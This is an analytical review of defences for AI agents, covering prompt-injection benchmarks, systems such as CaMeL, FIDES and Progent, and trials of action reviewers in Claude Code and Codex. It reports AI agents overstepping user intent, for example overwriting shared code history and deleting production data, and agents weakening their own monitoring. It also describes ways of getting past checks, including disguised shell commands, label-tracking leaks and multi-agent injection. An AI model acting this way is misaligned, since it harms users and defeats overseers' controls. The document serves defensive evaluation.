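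The newsletter article *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* criticizes the guide for naming no authors and citing no sources, and calls it a commercial. The article also finds errors in the guide's history of zero trust. The guide traces the idea to Stephen Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis, then skips to NIST's 2020 publication, omitting the Jericho Forum, Kindervag and Google. It also mentions a 2027 deadline for all federal agencies to adopt zero trust, but civilian agencies and the military have different targets.

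The complaint about sources is fair, because without them a reader can't find out why a control belongs in one tier and not another, or how much it reduces losses. The missing citations don't make the controls wrong, since most of them follow from principles that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. The critic calls the security content "competent" but goes too far in rejecting the guide's opening claim that perimeter defences can't keep up. The critic argues that perimeter defence stopped being the main strategy more than 15 years ago, but the US government was still announcing its move away from it in 2022, and its auditors are still waiting for many agencies to finish.

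The critic's favourite part of the guide is its test for any security measure, which is whether the measure makes an attack impossible or merely tedious. Agents don't get bored, so tedium may no longer deter an attacker who uses them. The critic doubts that this is entirely true, because running an agent costs money, and that doubt seems justified. Anthropic's own filters only make attacks tedious, yet a jailbreak that takes an expert a hundred hours is still out of reach for many people. But the test is useful for deciding where to put a fixed rule, since a company that can't tolerate even one leak of its payroll should want that leak to be impossible.

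*Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* accepts most of the guide's controls but argues that they leave a gap. An agent with a verified identity, a sandbox and an approved list of tools can still use one of those tools for something outside its task. The article proposes a separate authority that issues a short-lived grant for each operation, such as permission to run the tests in one repository for the next five minutes. Software outside the agent would check the grant before carrying out the operation.

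This meets several of the eight requirements, but it leaves the authority that issues the grant with the hard question of whether the operation belongs to the task. For a fixed business process like approving invoices, a company can list the steps in advance, and the authority can look them up. No such list exists for a request such as "find out why the export failed", so the authority needs the same judgement as the intent check.

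### NIST and agent identity

NIST's work so far bears mainly on the first requirement, a separate identity. SP 800-207A, an extension of NIST's zero trust publication, covers programs that call one another in the cloud and gives each running program its own identity. The frameworks that OpenAI's guide cites include NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and an analysis of the public's responses to questions about agent security. The guide also cites a draft on how agents should authenticate themselves, submitted to the body that sets internet standards. The draft is still in progress and isn't a standard.

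An agent that works across several companies' services needs an identity they all recognise, so common standards would be useful. OpenAI suggests that every access request should state who is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within what bounds, and how another system can verify all this. An identity standard could establish who is acting and for whom, and could help with verification, but it could not establish the purpose or bounds. In the pension example, the assistant could make an honest mistake and give its purpose as "routine email".

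### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's Rule of Two, from October 2025, avoids having to judge intent by limiting what an agent can combine. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval.

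The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", a warning about agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The rule is easy to apply, even before a company installs anything. The mail assistant has all three properties, so under the rule it could not have submitted the form unsupervised. The retailer's agent could not have sent its email unsupervised either, because it reads a supplier's ticket and has access to sales data. Many of the most useful office agents also have all three properties, so under the rule somebody still has to approve their actions.

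Willison objected that an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. The agent in Brauchler's weather example could buy a hundred books without any access to private data. Planted text can also pass between sessions if an agent saves notes in one and reads them in the next, so a new session is safer only if something has kept track of where the notes came from.

Both the Rule of Two and Clinton's advice put great weight on untrusted input. Clinton's review of a proposed agent starts by asking what untrusted content it will read, and if the answer is none, Clinton considers the risk specific to agents to be close to zero. That seems too optimistic. Clinton answered "none" for the incident-response agent because it read only Anthropic's own logs and chat, but production logs often include text typed by outsiders. That agent also found its own way to get code changed. The OpenAI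 agents that weakened their monitoring had routine instructions too. A company that relaxes its checks whenever the input looks safe would be unprotected against agents that misread their task.

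## Controlled tests of rule-based checks on agent actions

In the pension example, a label rule blocked the form without testing whether the request was genuine. Since 2025, several research teams have built agents with fixed rules like this one and attacked them in simulated offices and banks. Their results are the most direct evidence on claim D, that checking each action catches what filters miss and that the burden is bearable. The rules usually stopped nearly all the standard attacks, but some also blocked a lot of ordinary work.

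### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most of these teams used the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office with email and files, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The agent gets 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying the bill in a certain file. The researchers also wrote goals for an attacker, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account, and planted instructions that serve these goals in the data the agent reads. They paired every task with every goal in the same setting, which makes 629 pairs across the four settings. The bank, for example, has 16 tasks and nine goals, so it has 144 pairs. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a later version with more than 900 pairs.

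Utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. Attack success is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Ordinary code computes both by inspecting the simulated accounts and mailboxes after each run, because the same planted text might mislead a language model acting as judge.

An attack success rate means little without a measure of utility, since an agent that refused every request would score zero. Weak models can also look safer than they are, because they may try to follow the attacker's instructions and fail. In 2024 the best models completed less than 66 percent of the tasks, and attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in less than 25 percent of pairs.

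### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on Willison's two-model design, which is like the one in Brauchler's raincoat example.

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short Python program: open the file, extract the payee and the amount, and call the payment tool.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the file and returns the payee and the amount.
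3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its sources and permitted readers.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the call and the labels on its arguments. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each policy is a Python function that returns "allow" or "deny".

Text planted in the bill can change the values that the quarantined model returns, but it can't add a step to the program.

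In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. The agents completed 67 and 71 percent of the tasks with the policies off. With the policies on, both completed 37.5 percent, and no attack succeeded in any completed run.

The policies prevented few attacks, however. With the policies off, attacks succeeded in only one of 240 completed runs with GPT-5.2 and four of 382 with MiMo. Most of the protection seems to have come from writing the plan before reading anything untrusted. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file read that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Garby and colleagues did not run an undefended agent for comparison, so the models may have resisted some of the attacks on their own.

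Two of the five successful attacks involved a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model followed the design, but it wrote a program that could carry out any tool instruction in the file, which let an attacker choose the action.

Sixteen tasks are too few to measure the loss of utility precisely, but other tests found similar losses. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, and utility fell from 66.3 to 43.1 percent. On AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, a different system with comparable rules completed 15 tasks with its rules off and eight with them on, and CaMeL completed seven.

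CaMeL also increases token use and running time. With GPT-4o, the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Li and colleagues measured a running time 12.95 times as long on a subset of tasks. Planning ahead is especially awkward when an agent operates a desktop computer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) attributes much of the overhead there to the long plans the model has to write to cover everything that might appear on the screen.

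### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets an agent work step by step without a full plan in advance. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents, or query a quarantined model about them.

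For example, a user may ask the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one requests a meeting. The quarantined model can answer yes or no, which tells the main model what to do next without exposing it to the emails. If the main model opens an untrusted variable, all its later actions count as untrusted, and a fixed policy blocks the consequential ones.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack. The last column counts successful attacks in separate runs, after the researchers corrected AgentDojo's scoring.

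| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES without policies | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The correction was needed because AgentDojo had counted some attacks as successful even though a policy had blocked the tool call. It had also counted some actions that the policies are designed to permit.

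Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent with the same policies. Averaged over the four settings, the undefended agent completed 84 percent of tasks and FIDES with policies completed 50 percent. That is a large drop for a company that currently runs its agent without rules, though a better model reduces it. FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41 percent with GPT-4o.

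A better model can't recover all of the loss, because in about 43 percent of the banking and Slack tasks, the right action depends on what the agent reads. If a user tells the agent to make the payments described in a file, for example, the rule against acting on untrusted text forbids those payments.

The security result also depends on unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. They did this to get a clear baseline, which is a reasonable way to test the mechanism, but a company doesn't know in advance which types of data its attackers will use. If it labels too little as untrusted, attacks get through, and if it labels too much, the checks stop more work.

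### Progent

Progent restricts the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may give them (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do what an email from Alice says. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the agent needs permission to read mail and post to Slack. Later, the policy narrows the Slack permission to one recipient. If another email tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, Progent blocks the call because no rule permits sending email.

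A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent works. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the proposed policy P′ satisfies

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change takes effect automatically if the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked. Otherwise it needs approval. Shi and colleagues prove that an agent's permissions can therefore never grow without approval, even if an attacker has manipulated the model that proposes the changes.

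With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent without much loss of utility. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, it reduced attack success from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. But in these tests the researchers approved every policy expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The proof does not cover approved expansions, so the 1.0 percent mostly reflects how well GPT-4o writes rules. The first policy, with no updates, reduced attack success to 2.5 percent.

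No attack succeeded when a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6 percent of policy updates were expansions, so this review might be manageable. However, the reviewer was assumed to have strong security awareness, and a busy employee may approve more than that reviewer would.

Progent probably reduces utility less than CaMeL or FIDES because it lets the agent read untrusted text and act on it, as long as the call fits the rules. This also leaves more room for attacks. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks in which planted text persuades the agent to recommend a different, legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could falsify it instead, and that a person would be fooled too. That is a fair reason to exclude the attacks from a test of permissions, although they could still leave a customer with the wrong hotel.

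### Harder attacks

The standard AgentDojo attacks may now be so easy to stop that they don't distinguish good defences from mediocre ones. Li and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo and on AgentLAB, where an attacker spreads instructions over several records that the agent reads during a longer task. One was PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to remove suspicious text before the agent reads it. These are the results with Qwen3-max.

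| Defence | Utility, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 76.3% |
| PromptArmor | 63.2% | 0.8% | 60.3% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0.0% | 29.4% |

On AgentDojo, the filter stopped almost as many attacks as CaMeL and reduced utility by 3 points instead of 23. The filter is the better choice for a company that expects only these attacks. On AgentLAB, the filter let most attacks through. The systems with rules did much better, but about a third of attacks still succeeded against them. An automated attacker had refined AgentLAB's attack instructions in advance but did not adapt them to each defence. The kind of adaptive search that Nasr and colleagues used against detectors might have beaten the rules more often.

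ToolFence is Li and colleagues' own system, so they had an interest in the outcome of the comparison. It also combines fixed rules with model judgment. A model turns the user's request into permits, each specifying a tool, where its arguments must come from, the stage of the task and the number of uses. Fixed rules then check each call against the permits. If the agent needs a permit it doesn't have, a second model decides whether to grant one.

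The researchers tested ToolFence with parts removed, using Llama 3.3 70B on ASB. Without the checks on arguments, attack success rose from 5.1 to 24.0 percent. These checks catch an attacker who changes only the account number in a payment. Without the second model's grants, attack success stayed about the same, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3 to 35.8 percent. On this test, the fixed rules provided most of the security, and the second model's grants allowed work that the rules would have blocked.

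### What the proofs cover

CaMeL is designed so that untrusted text cannot add steps to a single agent's plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that this protection fails when several CaMeL agents work together. In the paper's example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The instruction doesn't affect either agent's plan. But the coordinator then includes the summary in its request to a notification agent, which treats the whole request as coming from a trusted user and writes a plan that includes the email.

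The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time with no defence, 0.2 percent with ordinary CaMeL agents and never with the separate channels. The researchers already had an attack that beat ordinary CaMeL despite its near-perfect result, so a low attack rate on a benchmark can't replace a proof about the whole system.

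Garby and colleagues found a subtler gap in how CaMeL tracks labels. Suppose a program must not reveal whether a bank balance is above a threshold. It starts with two public variables, A and B, both set to "true", and takes three steps:

1. If the balance is above the threshold, set A to "false".
2. If A is still "true", set B to "false".
3. If B is still "true", send an email to a stranger.

If the balance is high, A becomes "false" and CaMeL labels it secret. The program then skips the change to B, so B stays "true" and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, no email goes out, so the stranger can tell whether the balance is high by whether an email arrives. CaMeL does not prevent this leak because it updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. An attacker would still need the privileged model to write such a program, which is unlikely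 when that model reads only the user's request.

To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues built their own system and gave machine-checked proofs that secret data can't influence what an outsider observes, except for whether the program finishes. A similar guarantee prevents untrusted data from influencing protected actions unless the plan explicitly marks that data as trusted. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 75 percent of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with policies.

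Attacks succeeded in two of the system's 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The plan included a declaration that the file was trusted, so nothing in the proof failed. The system would have blocked this attack without such declarations, but it completed fewer ordinary tasks when run without them.

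### Who writes the policy

A proof that software enforces a policy is only as useful as the policy. Developers of CaMeL agents write the policies as code, and the FIDES researchers wrote three general ones. Progent and ToolFence have a language model write rules for each task, which saves work, but the model can write a bad rule that the software then enforces exactly as written. Villa and colleagues warn that handwritten policies are error-prone too, and that planted text could cause Progent's update step to relax its restrictions. The solver's check helps against such planted text only if someone rejects the looser restrictions.

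*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an idea of the work involved. Its policies covered 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, such as recipients and file paths, and needed 141 tests. A first audit found 18 problems, nine of them severe, including fields that accepted almost any text and rules that did not limit where data could go. The final audit found no remaining obstacle, but 24 kinds of action is few for a large company.

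A wrong policy can do harm by allowing too much or too little. In the ToolFence tests, a permit that specified only the tool admitted 89 percent of unauthorised banking calls. Adding limits on the source of the arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses reduced this to 6 percent. The researchers had added many calls at the wrong stage or beyond the permitted number, so the size of the improvement partly reflects their choice of attacks. Still, a company that approves a payment tool for an agent without further limits has clearly not restricted much.

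Even a correct policy does not prevent every harm. Planted text can make a summary misleading without triggering a forbidden call, and Progent does not try to prevent this. An agent can also make a mistake that the rules allow, such as paying the right supplier twice when no rule limits the number of payments.

### Rules for shell commands

Each AgentDojo tool does one thing, such as sending an email, whereas a shell command can do almost anything, and the same command can be written in many ways. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a system in which one component drafts an action, fixed rules approve or refuse it, a separate program runs approved actions, and a fourth component audits the record. The 313 test cases start from a proposed action, so they measure the checks, not how well an agent does its work.

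Jing used 117 working commands disguised to get past the rules, for example by writing a file's location in an unusual form. With no checks, 98.3 percent got through. Rules that matched the text of the command reduced this to 43.6 percent, and the full set of checks reduced it to 30.8 percent. Adding the operating system's sandbox, which limits where a program can write, lowered it to 7.7 percent. Anderson's argument for checking below the level of the program seems to hold for agents too.

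The 7.7 percent comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing tested the real sandbox, five of 66 commands (7.6 percent) took effect. The close match is a coincidence, because the simulation had not predicted that any of the five would succeed. One deleted a file outside the agent's folder because the file was on a different drive, which the sandbox did not protect from deletions.

The complete system also refused six of 54 ordinary operations (11.1 percent). The fixed rules had approved all six, but the sandbox had narrower limits. Aligning the two sets of limits might remove some of these refusals without weakening either check.

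For comparison, Jing instructed three language models to require approval before anything dangerous and gave each of them 150 cases five times. At settings meant to minimise randomness, each model gave the same verdict all five times in only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of cases. A fixed rule always gives the same verdict for the same command and policy, which makes it much easier to test. The models also permitted 94.7 percent of the disguised commands, but Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that the agent would approve its own requests. The models might have done better if a person had answered those requests.

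The tests found four defects in Jing's software that design reviews had missed. In an early version, an agent could get a harmless file approved and then replace it before it ran. Two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the exact contents of the file. Another defect let an agent use an approval more than once, so Jing made each approval valid for one use.

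*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested a larger set of 170 rules. Its software first rewrites disguised commands in their plain form, so a command that stores "rm" under another name and then uses that name to delete everything becomes an ordinary deletion. The rules can also connect steps across a session, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding it and sending it to a website. AgentTrust gave the right verdict on 95.0 percent of 300 test actions, usually within a few milliseconds.

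The rules judged 96.7 percent of 630 further actions correctly, but Yang had revised them before that final measurement, so the figure doesn't show how well they would handle unfamiliar commands. Like F1, overall accuracy doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. The evidence on speed is more convincing. Rules this fast add almost nothing to the time an agent takes, so CaMeL's slowness comes from its extra model calls, not from checking actions as such.

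### Realistic work and permissions

The hardest AgentDojo tasks need up to 18 tool calls, which is few for an agent that spends a day repairing software. Over longer tasks, wrongful blocks and untrusted labels would accumulate. AgentDojo also lacks a shell, which Jing's and Yang's tests include, though their tasks are shorter.

The permissions are simulated, as in the tests of guard models, and AgentDojo gives the banking agent only 11 tools. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with real tools and no special defence. Attacks succeeded 90.55 percent of the time against agents that decided one step at a time and 79.05 percent of the time against agents that planned first. The attacks differed from AgentDojo's, so the higher figures do not prove that real tools are more dangerous. But planning alone offered little protection in this test, unlike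 planning in CaMeL, where software holds the agent to its plan.

The benchmarks also score a blocked task only as a failure. At a company, the bill still has to be paid or the export repaired. The company can do the work by hand, loosen the rule, or let a person or another model approve an exception.

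## Trials and usage data on reviewers that approve each action

When fixed rules block a harmless task, a reviewer, either a person or a model, has to decide whether to make an exception. Programmers have tried both on a large scale, because coding agents run shell commands on their machines all day. Most published figures are about Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and some are about OpenAI's equivalent, Codex.

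### People who approve commands

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent. Anthropic attributes these high rates partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them.

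A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of what a coding agent does is harmless. OpenAI's model reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3 percent of single commands. This difference is also weak evidence of carelessness, since a plan gives a programmer much more to disagree with.

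The better evidence is that many users avoid approval prompts. In June 2026, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them. Almost half of command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python script to run, including one that deletes files or sends them to a stranger.

OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority let Codex run every command beginning with "python". One person had given it standing permission to start another copy of Codex with approvals switched off.

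A company that requires human approval for every action may therefore get much less review than its policy suggests.

### How auto mode checks a call

Auto mode replaces the person with a model. A call goes through up to five steps.

1. Ordinary software compares the call with fixed lists. Reading and searching files go ahead, and so does anything the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as the one for any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.
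2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, since the programmer can inspect them later with version control, which keeps a record of changes.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a language model. Its instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion, disabling logs and sending internal data outside. The model first gives a one-word verdict and errs on the side of blocking.
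4. If that verdict is to block, the model considers the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
5. A blocked call goes back to the agent with an explanation, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

Because of the first two steps, auto mode does not review every action. An agent could write a harmful script in the project folder without a review, but the reviewer has instructions to consider the script's contents when the agent tries to run it. A script that somebody else wrote, like the retailer's export script, is harder to judge because the reviewer doesn't receive what the agent reads.

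Anthropic gives the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's prose because it might persuade the reviewer that a dangerous command is safe. It removes tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. If a web page tells the agent to send a file of passwords to an outside address, the reviewer doesn't see the page, but it sees the call that would send the passwords and can recognise that the user never asked for this.

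Anthropic tested giving the reviewer more or less to read. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the reviewer worse at recognising actions that went beyond the user's request. A reviewer that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The chosen design also has a drawback. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

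Auto mode also has an input filter, a probe that scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they appear to contain planted instructions. Tests of auto mode against prompt injection therefore measure the filter and the reviewer together.

Agents that delegate work to other agents need another check. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if it came from a user, so a reviewer would treat everything in it as authorised. Groups of CaMeL agents had the same weakness. Auto mode reviews the instruction when the first agent delegates the work, then reviews the second agent's actions before its results return to the first.

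### Codex Auto-review

Codex relies more on a sandbox, where the agent can read files, edit an approved folder and run local commands without asking. It needs approval for anything outside the sandbox. Auto-review sends those requests to a separate model instead of a person. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

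Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agents took 9,280 of them within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those cases the agent found a safer alternative, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720.

The sandbox protects files outside the approved folder without relying on a model's judgement. But the reviewer never examines actions inside the sandbox, where Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could do harm.

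The reviewer, GPT-5.4 with little time to reason, was tested on artificial cases. It refused 90.3 percent of actions that went further than the user wanted, and 99.3 percent of actions that served planted instructions to run an attacker's code, reveal secrets or upload data. GPT-5.4 was used in this role although more powerful models had been better at recognising both danger and what the user intended. Villa and colleagues' theoretical point, that a sound filter may have to be roughly as capable as the model it guards, seems to matter in practice too.

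### Anthropic's first tests

Before releasing auto mode in March 2026, Anthropic tested it on three sets of calls. It ran and paid for these tests itself.

| Calls | Error measured | One-word verdict only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

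The reasoning step removed most of the false alarms, but it also released some dangerous actions that the one-word verdict would have stopped.

Even at 0.4 percent, false blocks add up over a long task. The chance of at least one in 200 reviewed calls is

1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 0.55

or about 55 percent, if the blocks are independent. That would be a serious burden if each one ended the task. In auto mode a false block usually costs one more attempt, so the burden is closer to that of a colleague who occasionally asks for a different approach.

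The 52 overreaching actions are a more important test, because they came from real work and involved no attacker. The reviewer missed nine of them, or 17 percent, and with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, and the reviewer might miss more of the overreaching actions that nobody noticed.

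In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a programmer asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the agent tries to overwrite the shared history of the code, and the reviewer accepts the request as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Deciding what a task includes was also the hardest check in the pension example, and a capable model still gets it wrong fairly often.

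Anthropic concluded that auto mode was much safer than skipping the prompts, but arguably worse than a person who reviews every action carefully.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic then measured how carefully people review. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the request.

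The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89 percent.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. Having the testers review every command that auto mode let through would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

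The setting was artificial in ways that probably made the testers less careful than a programmer at work. The code wasn't theirs, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Somebody approving a command that will run on a real customer database has a better reason to read it. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were obviously dangerous, while real overreach is often harder to spot.

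Within the trial, testers blocked about 17 percent of commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This is better evidence of fatigue than the overall figure, because everyone worked in the same artificial setting. It isn't conclusive, since people who approve requests without reading them may also get through more prompts.

Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. The low rate of false blocks in March suggests it wasn't blocking nearly everything, though that rate came from an earlier version.

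Better-motivated testers would probably have narrowed the gap, perhaps by a lot, but they would have had to block more than six times as many commands to close it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that a model is a better reviewer than a person who has to approve every few steps. He adds that auto mode would still have allowed 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

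### Apollo Research's attacks

In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, the British AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and kept another secret. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a code repository is public.

On the secret set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The secret set is the fairer test, because Anthropic had used the other set to improve the reviewer.

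These attacks were more malicious than anything a coding agent normally does unprompted, so 7 percent isn't an estimate for ordinary work. Neither company names who paid for the pilot in its account. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no figures. It also invites other developers to commission similar tests, so Apollo has a commercial interest in this kind of work.

Apollo Research also asks when a reviewer should step in. Objecting when the agent first makes a risky change may block work that would never have caused harm, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes the change leaves fewer chances to stop it.

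### The comparison with Codex

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both coding agents against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data. The table also includes Anthropic's later test on 110 browser scenarios, each run ten times.

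| Test | Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Trajectory Labs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Anthropic, browser | Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Anthropic, browser | Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| Anthropic, browser | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% |
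| Anthropic, browser | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

In Trajectory Labs' test, the Claude models resisted almost every attack on their own, so auto mode had few attacks left to stop. The result is therefore very weak evidence about auto mode, though it is good evidence about the models. Anthropic paid for the test, but it gives clearer support to OpenAI's reviewer, which prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

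The comparison may also be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could have changed them. Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the extra safeguards in the two companies' own browser products.

None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they repeated only 72 scenarios, so the result is weaker evidence than 720 different scenarios would give. If auto mode failed in 4 percent of all such scenarios, a sample of 72 would still contain no failures about one time in 20.

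Anthropic's browser test is more informative about auto mode, since more attacks succeeded without it. Attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in 18 of the 110 scenarios without safeguards and in one with auto mode. Attacks on Fable 5.1, a newer model, succeeded in ten scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. The figures don't show whether the probe or the reviewer was responsible for the reduction.

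In both tests, the attackers had developed their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model without auto mode. They had no chance to adapt those attacks to the reviewer, and adaptive attacks defeated most of the injection detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested.

Anthropic used an adaptive attacker in a separate coding test of Fable 5.1. The attacker was an automated system from the security company Gray Swan, trained on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on. It succeeded in 56.9 percent of its attempts without safeguards and 12.8 percent with the probe. It had 200 attempts per scenario, and even with the probe it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40. These results cover only the input filter. Testing the action reviewer against the same attacker would be much more useful than another test in which no attacks succeed.

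In the same test, a filter against one danger, hacking, made the agent more vulnerable to another, being hijacked. The filter sent about 64 percent of the requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and every successful attack came through that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked.

Newer agents may also make fewer mistakes for a reviewer to catch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse. Reviewers' results on an older agent may not apply to a newer one, whose remaining mistakes could be subtler.

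### Records of ordinary use

Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4 percent.

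This comparison is weaker than the trial because users chose their own mode. Some switch to manual approval when a mistake would be serious. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customers' accounts that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each call by hand when working on live infrastructure. Manual sessions may therefore contain more harm partly because they involve more dangerous work.

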